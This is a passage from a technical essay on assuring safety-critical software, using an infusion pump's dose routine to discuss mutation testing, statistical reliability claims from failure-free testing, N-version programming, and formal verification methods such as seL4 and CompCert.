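The last one is an equivalent mutant, meaning that it behaves the same as the original. At a rate of exactly 200, it replaces 200 with 200. The tests kill three of the five mutants that can be killed, so the mutation score is 60% despite full MC/DC. Adding tests at 200 and 201, with no override or sensor fault, kills the other two and raises the score to 100%. If nobody notices that the last mutant is equivalent, the score stops at five out of six, or 83%, and the tester wastes time looking for a test that cannot exist.

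No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and checking surviving mutants by hand is slow and error-prone. Inozemtseva and Holmes used a common shortcut, treating as equivalent every mutant that the developers' complete suite failed to kill. This removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the program. The shortcut guarantees the complete suite a perfect score, so a supplier who calculates a score this way has proved nothing about the quality of the tests. A reviewer should ask how many surviving mutants the supplier dismissed, and why.

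SQLite's script changes each branch instruction in the compiled code in two ways, once so that the program always jumps there and once so that it never does. With more than 20,000 branches and up to five minutes per run, a full pass could take over four months on one machine, although the tests catch many of the changes within seconds. Some of the changes they miss are harmless. In one case, the change makes a table lookup slower, but the database still gives the right answer. The developers mark such branches in the source so that the script skips them.

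How well a mutation score predicts the detection of real defects depends on how closely mutants resemble those defects. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Just and colleagues studied 357 real defects and found that, for 73% of them, the tests that exposed the defect also killed mutants that earlier tests had missed. Another 32 defects would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and the remaining 63 had no obvious mutation that a tool could have made. Mutation scores also tracked the detection of real defects more closely than statement coverage did.

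Chen and colleagues object convincingly to a later experiment that found only a weak link among suites of equal size. For one defect, 23 of the 6,068 tests could expose it, so a random tenth of the tests exposed it more than 90% of the time. With so few suites missing the defect, even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.56. In their own experiment, choosing tests by coverage until it was complete, and then by mutants, gave the best results.

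Mutation testing is therefore a stricter check than coverage, and it is reasonable to require it for code as small as the dose routine. (It can also test a specification, by checking whether the mutants violate it.) But mutation testing can only change existing code. A tool can delete `or sensor_fault` and see whether any test fails, but it can't do the same for an air-in-line check that the programmer forgot to write, because there is no code to delete.

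## How much reliability failure-free testing can demonstrate

Coverage and mutation scores measure how thorough the tests are, but a regulator also wants to know how often the pump will fail. Testers can measure this directly by running the pump on inputs drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use. Tests written to reach a particular branch or boundary don't count towards this measurement, because they aren't a sample of real use. Nobody will license a pump with a known defect, so the useful result is normally an unbroken run of passes, long enough to show that failures are acceptably rare.

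### Counting failure-free demands

Call each occasion on which a nurse programs an infusion a demand. Suppose the pump fails on any demand with probability *p*, and that one demand has no influence on the next. The pump then passes *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence *C* chooses *n* so that

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

and, if the pump passes all *n*, rejects any failure probability of *p* or more. Rearranging gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). For a failure probability of 10⁻³ and 99% confidence, *n* is 4,603. This is a practical number. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear utility that volunteered to support exactly this claim for a reactor's software-based protection system, with 5,000 simulated demands and no failures allowed.

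If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λt). Showing with confidence *C* that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes −ln(1 − *C*) / λ hours without failure. At 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95% confidence, that is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need 340 years. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the general rule that a claim of 10⁻ˣ failures per demand or hour takes 3 × 10ˣ failure-free demands or hours at 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%.

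| Claimed upper limit | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour ("major" in aviation) | 34 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour ("hazardous") | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour ("catastrophic") | 340,000 years | 530,000 years |

Even a large fleet has not flown enough hours to demonstrate the target in the last row. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) note in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that the Airbus A320 family had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each, and that Airbus flight control systems had apparently had no critical failure. Roughly 160 million hours without a failure would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the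 failure rate is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That limit is about twenty times the target rate, even if every aircraft had run the same software throughout.

### What 99% confidence leaves open

Littlewood and Wright call it dangerously misleading to treat a pump that has passed 4,603 demands as one that fails once in a thousand. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how likely the assessor thought each failure probability was before the test) and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 passes leave a 99% probability that the true failure probability is below 10⁻³. But the remaining 1% covers everything from one failure in a thousand to failing every time. After those passes, the chance of no failures is 99% over the next 46 demands, but only 82% over the next 1,000.

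Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for continuous running. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance they should give it of running another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). So *x* failure-free hours give about even odds of another *x*. After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, the chance of lasting a further million hours is about 0.1%. To reach even odds of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer must essentially start the test already believing that the software is that reliable.

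A supplier's track record doesn't provide the missing confidence either. If a development method has produced *n* systems and all of them met their targets, then by the same kind of reasoning, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

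### When the tests don't resemble real use

An operational profile describes which situations a system will encounter in service and how often. Littlewood and Wright explain how engineers built one for the reactor. The engineers listed types of demand, such as a pipe break that loses coolant, and then the details that could vary within each type, such as the size and position of the break. To generate a test, they randomly drew a type and then its details, using the probabilities they expected in operation. A profile for the pump might start with the kind of ward, then add the patient's weight, the drug and its concentration.

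The numbers above hold only for the profile that the tests came from. Suppose one infusion in 10,000 in that profile is for a newborn whose rate the dose routine rounds down to zero. There is a 63% chance that 4,603 random demands will include no such infusion, so the pump will probably pass. The claim of 10⁻³ would be true for a hospital that matches the profile, but not for a neonatal ward.

A profile can also mislead when it is almost entirely accurate. Ladkin describes software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maintainer's operating records will usually contain no examples of this. If the new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though the two profiles differ at only one point. The workshop branch in the pump that turns off all alarms at a dose of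 9,999 would behave the same way. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals in any way, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

The formula also assumes that the failure probability is the same on every demand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that this is unwarranted for most software, because most software has memory. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure, and fail the next day.

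The pump with a 32-bit running total has the same problem. If a hospital ran 1,000 pumps at the maximum rate for 100 days, it would collect 2.4 million failure-free hours. The formula would then put the failure rate below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, but the total would overflow on day 249 in every pump still running.

These objections rule out careless uses of the formula, but I don't think they rule out the formula itself. Daniels and Tudor allow that it may suit a simple interlock with no memory. Ladkin extends this to software that returns to a known starting state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do. The original dose routine also qualifies, because it stores nothing between calls. The tester must also detect every failure, so the oracle problem applies here too.

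### After a failure or a change

If the pump fails on its thousandth demand, the developers will find the defect and fix it. They might then propose to restart the same test of 4,602 demands from zero. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the 999 passes. The early failure is evidence that the software is poor, and the restarted test ignores it. Also, if the developers repeat the test often enough, almost any software will eventually pass by luck.

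With the same uniform prior, if the software fails on the thousandth demand, the repaired version must pass 5,635 more. This rises to 6,634 if the failure comes on the first demand and falls to 2,033 if it comes on the last. Littlewood and Wright are uneasy about the 2,033 figure because a system that fails late gets a shorter second test. If the target is instead a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, even a failure on the last demand requires a second test of 4,627 demands, longer than the first.

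All these figures assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair succeeds, but a bad repair could make the software worse by any amount, and no test of the old version can rule that out. Daniels and Tudor therefore hold that any change, including a change of hardware, restarts the count unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier results. If the manufacturer moves the dose routine to a cheaper processor that keeps only 16 bits of each product, a million passes on the old processor no longer count, even though the source code is unchanged. A proof that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input would justify keeping the count, but an engineer's opinion that the change was small would not.

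### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers could also start before the software is finished. They could record how the failure rate falls as they remove defects, then fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to predict later failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how far such models would help with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. To meet that target at ten inputs a second, the software may fail on no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs.

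Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 defects to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last defect would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also tried a much easier case, with one input a minute and tests running a thousand times faster than real operation. The estimates still ranged from 19 to 66 years.

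Testing first finds the defects that cause frequent failures, which leaves the rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with failure data from a command and control system. The total time spent testing was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th, so each improvement required proportionally more testing than the one before. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the defects caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running. Fitting a more sophisticated curve to the data can't solve this problem, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

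### Several versions and a vote

Engineers guard against hardware breakdowns by installing spares, and N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write the program separately from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 in 10¹² inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one run per second this gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. If the versions don't fail independently, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

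In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. In the mid-1980s, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

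Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But some inputs made eight versions fail at once. If the versions had failed independently, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, the chance of seeing even one such input in a million would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

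The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several former students. They objected that the programs were casual classroom work, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

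In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that, as far as they could find, the UCLA group had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for independence, because different faults can also make versions fail together. Many of the faults that did so in Knight and Leveson's versions looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Independence was also rejected in a later NASA experiment, which used 20 versions written at four universities by a method close to UCLA's.

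I find the reply convincing on the narrow point, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed. Voting still greatly reduced failures in their experiments. Groups of three versions failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, against 0.0007 for a single version, though this was more than twenty times worse than independence would have given. The experiments don't show how professional teams with a stricter process would do, and Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been enough for life-critical software.

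Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect versions written by different teams to fail on the same inputs, however well the teams are isolated. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, and another version is more likely to fail on it too. Three teams programming the pump might all overlook the newborn, and if the specification wrongly calls for rounding down, all three versions will agree on the wrong answer.

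Measuring the dependence between versions directly would again require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours and fail together once in 10⁷. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who therefore assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) nonetheless reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models make extra versions easy to produce. Versions written by language models can share errors too.

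### Twenty years later

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was right, and noted that some requirements had become harder to meet. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in 10⁹ demands, compared with 10⁷ for Sizewell B. They also corrected the common misreading that they had proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often given as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

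Cheap computing had moved that limit. At a million tests a second, the dose routine could run 3 × 10⁹ random demands in 50 minutes, enough to claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per demand at 95% confidence. At the 320 tests a second that Ashmore measured with a full oracle, the same number would take about three and a half months. At these speeds, as Littlewood and Strigini observed, the doubts shift from the length of the test to whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. I would add the profile to that list.

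Daniels and Tudor are less pessimistic about aviation. They point out that after nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. This record is good evidence that the process works, but it became available only after the aircraft had flown, and the regulator has to decide about a new system before it flies.

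### Starting from a stronger belief

If tests can't supply enough confidence, the rest has to come from what the assessor had good reason to believe before testing. Inspecting a program or proving it correct suggests that it may have no defects at all, rather than that it has a particular failure rate, such as 10⁻⁷. Zhao and colleagues therefore work with a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software will never fail in a given environment. A claim of perfection doesn't weaken with time. For an assessor to be 99% sure of no failures in 100 demands, the failure probability per demand has to be about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands it has to be about 10⁻⁶. An assessor who is 99% sure of perfection is at least 99% sure of no failures in any number of demands.

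A proof and a test then do different jobs. Suppose an assessor thinks the dose routine is either perfect or fails with some fixed probability. Bayes' theorem gives the belief in perfection after 4,603 passes:

| Belief in perfection before the tests | Afterwards, if an imperfect routine would fail once in 1,000 demands | Afterwards, if it would fail once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 51.2% |
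| 90% | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

The tests nearly rule out frequent failures but provide little evidence against rare ones, so almost all the confidence about rare failures has to come from the proof. The tests are still worth running because some of the problems that can make a proof misleading would cause frequent failures. For example, if the proof assumed doses per hour and the hospital prescribes them per minute, the first realistic test with an independent oracle would probably reveal the mismatch.

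Nobody has a rigorous way to turn a proof into a figure such as 99%. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 article that nobody collects the obvious evidence, which is how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Until somebody does, the number in the first column is a judgement, and a reviewer should ask what it is based on.

Probability of perfection also offers a way round the independence problem. Suppose a complicated main system fails on one demand in a thousand, and a separate backup is so simple that the assessor puts the chance of its being imperfect at 1%. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed that the probability of both failing on the same demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. Multiplying two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, but this calculation requires much less because it assumes that an imperfect backup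 fails every time the main system does. It also treats the two starting figures as known, when in practice the assessor will be unsure of both.

### The price of caution

Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

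Using the least favourable prior can give very pessimistic results. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a stated probability of perfection and one further belief, and considered the answer too pessimistic to be of much practical interest. They then let the assessor exclude priors that seemed unreasonable, provided this happened before anyone saw the test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a general version of the problem and compared their results with Littlewood and Wright's. With the uniform prior, it took 4,602 failure-free demands to support a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. When the assessor stated only how much probability that prior gave to each of three ranges, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges' boundaries. Under some partial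 beliefs, no amount of later success is enough after a single failure.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied the same caution to the assumption that tests don't influence one another. In their model, each result, whether a failure or a success, may make the same result more likely on the next demand. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first, so software that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million.

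They considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that test results were positively linked in some way, and took the worst case consistent with that doubt. At first, confidence rose with each pass almost as the standard calculation predicts. Then it levelled off, and after enough passes it fell towards zero. There is a sensible idea behind this fall. After a very long run of successes, an assessor should begin to wonder whether the tests are too easy or the oracle no longer detects failures. For example, a pump would pass every test if the comparison script reported "pass" whatever the rate.

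The assessor's other beliefs affect how soon the decline begins, and it begins later if the assessor was already confident in the software. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results also suggest that doubts about independence matter much less if the assessor has some justified belief, before testing, that the software contains no faults.

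## How a program is proved correct and what such proofs have achieved

To believe that software has no faults before testing it, an assessor needs evidence that doesn't come from running it, such as a proof. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces proofs of program correctness back to Alan Turing in 1949. The early proofs were on paper and dealt with simple programs, but computers now check the steps and often find them too.

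Formal verification has three main families of methods. Deductive verification derives logical conditions from the program's text and proves them. Model checking explores every state of a finite model. Abstract interpretation calculates with approximations, such as ranges of values, that cover everything the program could do.

### A contract for the dose routine

Deductive verification starts with a contract. The precondition is what a routine may assume when it starts, and the postcondition is what it must guarantee when it ends. In this contract for the dose routine, *q* is the dose times the weight divided by the concentration, rounded down:

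```
requires: nothing beyond three 16-bit inputs
ensures:  if weight = 0 or concentration = 0:
              rate = 0 and the alarm is on
          otherwise, if q <= MAX_RATE:
              rate = q and the alarm is off
          otherwise:
              rate = MAX_RATE and the alarm is on
```

The contract calculates *q* in ordinary arithmetic, where numbers have no size limit. If the contract used 16-bit arithmetic, as a faulty program might, both results would wrap round in the same way, and the proof would succeed even though the program gave 0.4 millilitres per hour for a patient who needs 7.0.

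A tool then turns the code and the contract into verification conditions, which are formulas that together guarantee the postcondition. It can do this by working backwards from the end of the routine. For example, a statement about `rate` is true after `rate := MAX_RATE` if the same statement, with MAX_RATE in place of `rate`, was true before. Each `if` creates a separate condition for each branch, so the dose routine has three:

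- If the weight or the concentration is zero, the routine returns 0 with the alarm on, as the contract requires.
- If neither is zero and *q* is at most 200, it returns *q* with the alarm off.
- If neither is zero and *q* is above 200, it returns 200 with the alarm on.

These three short arguments cover all 2⁴⁸ inputs, but they depend on the computer calculating *q* correctly. A verifier that models machine arithmetic therefore adds a condition for every operation that could go wrong.

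### Where the verifier rejects the code

Suppose the programmer's first version has no check for zero and uses 16 bits for everything. The verifier can't prove that the concentration is nonzero at the division, because a concentration of zero is a counterexample. The programmer could make a nonzero concentration a precondition, but then every part of the program that calls the routine must guarantee it. Adding the check solves the problem inside the routine.

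The verifier also has to prove that the product of dose and weight is at most 65,535. A dose of 100 and a weight of 700 give 70,000, so this proof fails too. The proof would succeed with a precondition limiting the product to 65,535, but it would no longer apply to a 70 kg adult on that dose. Calculating the product as an unsigned 32-bit number is better, because the largest possible product, 65,535² or 4,294,836,225, is below the 32-bit limit of 4,294,967,295.

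This repair is easy to get wrong in C. On a processor with 32-bit integers, C converts two unsigned 16-bit numbers to *signed* 32-bit numbers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647, before multiplying them. The product of a dose of 50,000 and a weight of 50,000 would exceed that maximum, and the C standard doesn't define what happens then. The programmer has to convert one of the numbers to an unsigned 32-bit number before multiplying.

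One more condition fails because the routine stores the quotient in a 16-bit `rate` before applying the cap. With a dose of 256, a weight of 256 and a concentration of 1, *q* is 65,536, which wraps to 0. The pump would stop with the alarm off, although the contract requires a rate of 200 with the alarm on. If the programmer keeps the quotient in 32 bits until after the cap, the verifier can prove every condition. The newborn in the earlier example still gets no drug, because the contract itself rounds down.

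*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes VCC, a tool that works this way on C programs. Programmers write contracts as annotations in the source code. VCC turns the annotated code into formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, much as bounded model checking does. If the solver can't complete a proof, the programmer can help only by adding or changing annotations.

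VCC checks each function separately. When it checks code that calls the dose routine, it uses only the routine's contract, not its body. The contract must therefore be strong enough for the callers' proofs but not too hard to prove. Baumann and colleagues used VCC on core parts of PikeOS, an operating system used in avionics, and concluded that writing specifications had become a bigger obstacle than proving them.

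### Loops and the midpoint of binary search

The dose routine has no loops. For a loop, the verifier needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass. A solver often can't find one, so the programmer has to supply it.

Binary search is a standard example. It looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly comparing the value with the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain it. Two variables, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the remaining range. The invariant is that if the value is in the array, it is in that range. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole array, and it stays true because each pass discards only elements that can't match. If the range becomes empty, the value isn't in the array. The range shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end.

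Jon Bentley published a proof of binary search in the book *Programming Pearls*, and tested the program as well. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it had a bug, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same one. Both calculated the midpoint like this:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Java's standard integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program searches an array of 1.2 billion elements for the last one. By the fourth pass, `low` is 1,050,000,000 and `high` is 1,199,999,999. Their sum is too large and wraps to a negative number, which the program halves to get position −1,022,483,648. Java stops with an error when the program looks there, while in C anything may happen. The bug was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the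 book, so ordinary tests had little chance of exposing it.

Bentley's argument about halving the range was sound, but the claim that this line calculates the average is true only of ordinary integers, not the computer's. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would require a proof that `low + high` stays within the limit, which is impossible unless the array's size is restricted. SBV, a programming library that passes such questions to a solver, uses this bug as an example and detects the overflow. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` instead removes the bug, because neither the difference nor the result can be larger than `high`.

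Bloch concluded that a proof isn't enough and programmers must also test. That is good advice, but the example is mainly evidence against proofs that ignore machine arithmetic. Bloch's first fix for C had a similar mistake, which a reader pointed out in 2008. It added two signed integers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if the sum overflows.

### Exploring every state of a model

Model checking suits problems that arise from the order of events, such as the defect that lets a nurse clear the concentration after the dose routine checks that it isn't zero but before the routine divides by it.

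A model of this defect needs only six states. The routine is about to check, about to divide or finished, and the concentration is either zero or not. Starting with a nonzero concentration and a routine about to check, the model checker follows every step that either the routine or the keypad could take next. It finds a sequence in which the routine checks the concentration, the nurse clears the field, and the routine then divides by zero. If the programmer makes the routine copy the concentration once and use the copy for both the check and the division, the checker can explore all the states of the new model and confirm that none leads to a division by zero.

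This covers every possible timing of the nurse's key press, which the 2⁴⁸ tests on a single thread did not. But the result applies only to the model, and whoever built it assumed that only the difference between zero and nonzero mattered and that nothing else could change the copy. Checking also quickly becomes impractical as models grow, for the same reason that exhaustive testing does.

The model checkers SLAM and BLAST can automatically prove specific properties of C programs, such as that device drivers use the operating system's functions correctly (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). In 2009, such tools could not prove the full behaviour of a realistic operating-system kernel.

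### Approximating every run

An abstract interpreter analyzes all runs together, for example by recording only the range of each variable. For the dose routine, one pass through the code covers every input. The interpreter starts with each input between 0 and 65,535. After the check for zero, the weight and the concentration are both between 1 and 65,535, so the division is safe. The product is between 0 and 4,294,836,225, which fits in an unsigned 32-bit number, and after the cap the rate is between 0 and 200.

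The ranges include every value that can occur, and may include some that never do. If the analysis finds no possible division by zero, the program cannot divide by zero, but a warning may be a false alarm. Suppose the programmer stores the result of the zero check in a variable called `inputs_ok` and tests that variable just before dividing. The code is safe, but an analyser that tracks each variable's range separately does not record the link between `inputs_ok` and the concentration. It will warn about a division by zero, and an engineer has to investigate or use a more precise analysis.

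The best-known example of this method in aviation is Astrée, an analyser that researchers at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed and Airbus used on its flight control software. It looks for run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, overflows and reads outside an array. If it reports no possible errors, the program has no errors of the kinds it covers, provided the assumptions about the inputs and the computer are right. The program could still move the control surfaces the wrong way, since that would not be a run-time error.

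Many other static analysers (tools that examine code without running it) don't offer this guarantee. They look for suspicious patterns and can miss errors, so a reviewer who reads that one found nothing should ask whether it was designed to find every error of the kind in question.

### Proof assistants and the choice of method

Some proofs are too difficult for any automatic tool. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq, a person guides the proof and the software checks each step. Ringer and colleagues focus on assistants that produce a complete record of the proof, which a small program then checks. A mistake in the much larger software that helped to find the proof therefore can't make a false proof pass. Klein and colleagues chose a proof assistant for an operating-system kernel because this approach isn't limited to particular properties or to finite numbers of states. However,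 it takes a lot of skilled work.

A pump manufacturer could use several of these methods. Abstract interpretation could check all the pump's software for run-time errors, and a model checker could examine how the keypad, the alarm and the motor interact. The dose routine is small enough for deductive verification with a solver. Few manufacturers could justify using a proof assistant for a single pump, but they could use an operating system that others have already proved correct.

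### What "verified" can mean

Each of these methods lets a supplier call a pump "formally verified", but the word covers several different properties:

| What somebody proved | What this would mean for the pump | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | The dose routine never divides by zero or overflows. | It could return a rate of 0 for every patient. |
| One safety property | The rate never exceeds the cap. | It could still be 0 for every patient. |
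| Functional correctness | The rate and the alarm match the contract for every input. | The answer could take a minute to arrive. |
| Integrity | The software for the wireless display can't change the rate without authorisation. | The dose routine could calculate the wrong rate. |
| Confidentiality | The display software can't read patient records without authorisation. | It might be able to change them. |
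| Timing | The routine always finishes within 10 milliseconds. | It could return the wrong rate on time. |

Proving one of these does not generally prove the others. Functional correctness proofs often rule out run-time errors as well, but the specification may allow one program to read another's data, or may omit timing. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) lists four properties that verifiers usually prove for kernels that keep programs apart: separation of data, control of information flow, separation in time, and isolation of faults.

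Regulators are beginning to make similar distinctions. A draft European standard for operating systems lists formal verification of functional correctness, of integrity and of confidentiality as three separate ways to reduce risk, according to an abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026. June Andronick, chief executive of the verification company Proofcraft, contributed the three items.

### seL4

The best-known proof of a complete piece of system software is of the seL4 microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. In a drug pump, seL4 could isolate the dose routine from the wireless display software, so that a defect in the display software could not corrupt the dose.

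Klein and colleagues completed the first proof of the kernel in 2009. It covered 8,700 lines of C and had two stages, both done in Isabelle/HOL. An abstract specification describes what each of the kernel's operations must do, and a more detailed one, generated from a working prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. They first proved that the detailed specification permits only behavior that the abstract one allows, and then that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. The C code therefore does only what the abstract specification allows.

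Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are properties that had to remain true after every operation. One was that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

The second stage found 144 defects in the C code. Many were simple, such as typos and misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or make it insecure. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 255, while one part of the code checked for 0. The first stage had led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half because of bugs in the algorithms or design.

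According to Klein and colleagues, students using the kernel in projects and developers adapting it to another processor had already found 16 defects before the C proof began in earnest. Zhao describes these as found during testing, but there was no systematic test campaign, so comparing them with the 144 found by proof is not a fair comparison of the two methods. The kernel's 160 known defects amount to about 18 per thousand lines, while Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives one to three as a rule of thumb for software. This suggests that the code was still quite immature, and thorough testing would probably have found many of the 144. The figures are good evidence that the proof found defects, but they don't show how many would have survived a good test campaign.

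The whole proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went mostly into tools and research that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six. AI may reduce the effort much further. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal.

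Changing verified software also takes extra work, because the old proof doesn't automatically cover the new version. One new operation took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a year of one person's time. A manufacturer who plans frequent updates should budget for this work.

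### What is proved about seL4 today

The proofs now go well beyond the original one and run to over a million lines. For some versions of the kernel, they show that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code should, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel controls the flow of information between programs, and other proofs cover integrity and availability.

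The proofs that apply vary with the processor and settings. Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, as of May 2026 the version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors had a proof of functional correctness but no security proofs, and no verified version covered the kernel's startup code or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single processor core and assume that the hardware works as specified. They also don't rule out timing leaks, where one program learns a secret by measuring how long something takes.

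Timing guarantees come from separate work, in which researchers calculated the longest time each kernel operation could take on particular processors. A newer version of seL4 can also limit how much processor time a program uses. Heiser gives the example of a network driver restricted to 2 microseconds in every 10. On a pump, this would stop a flood of network messages from delaying the dose calculation. The release notes for version 16 (seL4, 2026) report that this newer version has a proof of functional correctness on 64-bit RISC-V processors, while the proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. Work on these proofs uncovered some of the issues fixed in that release.

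The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, despite frequent tests and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified versions and small ones in code that the proofs assume is correct. This is the project's own count, but an impressive record for about 10,000 lines of kernel code. The record doesn't show that the kernel does everything its users want. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

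### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Coq that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. Ringer and colleagues report that the original version had about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13% was the compiler itself and the rest was specification and proof. Developers have since used CompCert to compile flight control software.

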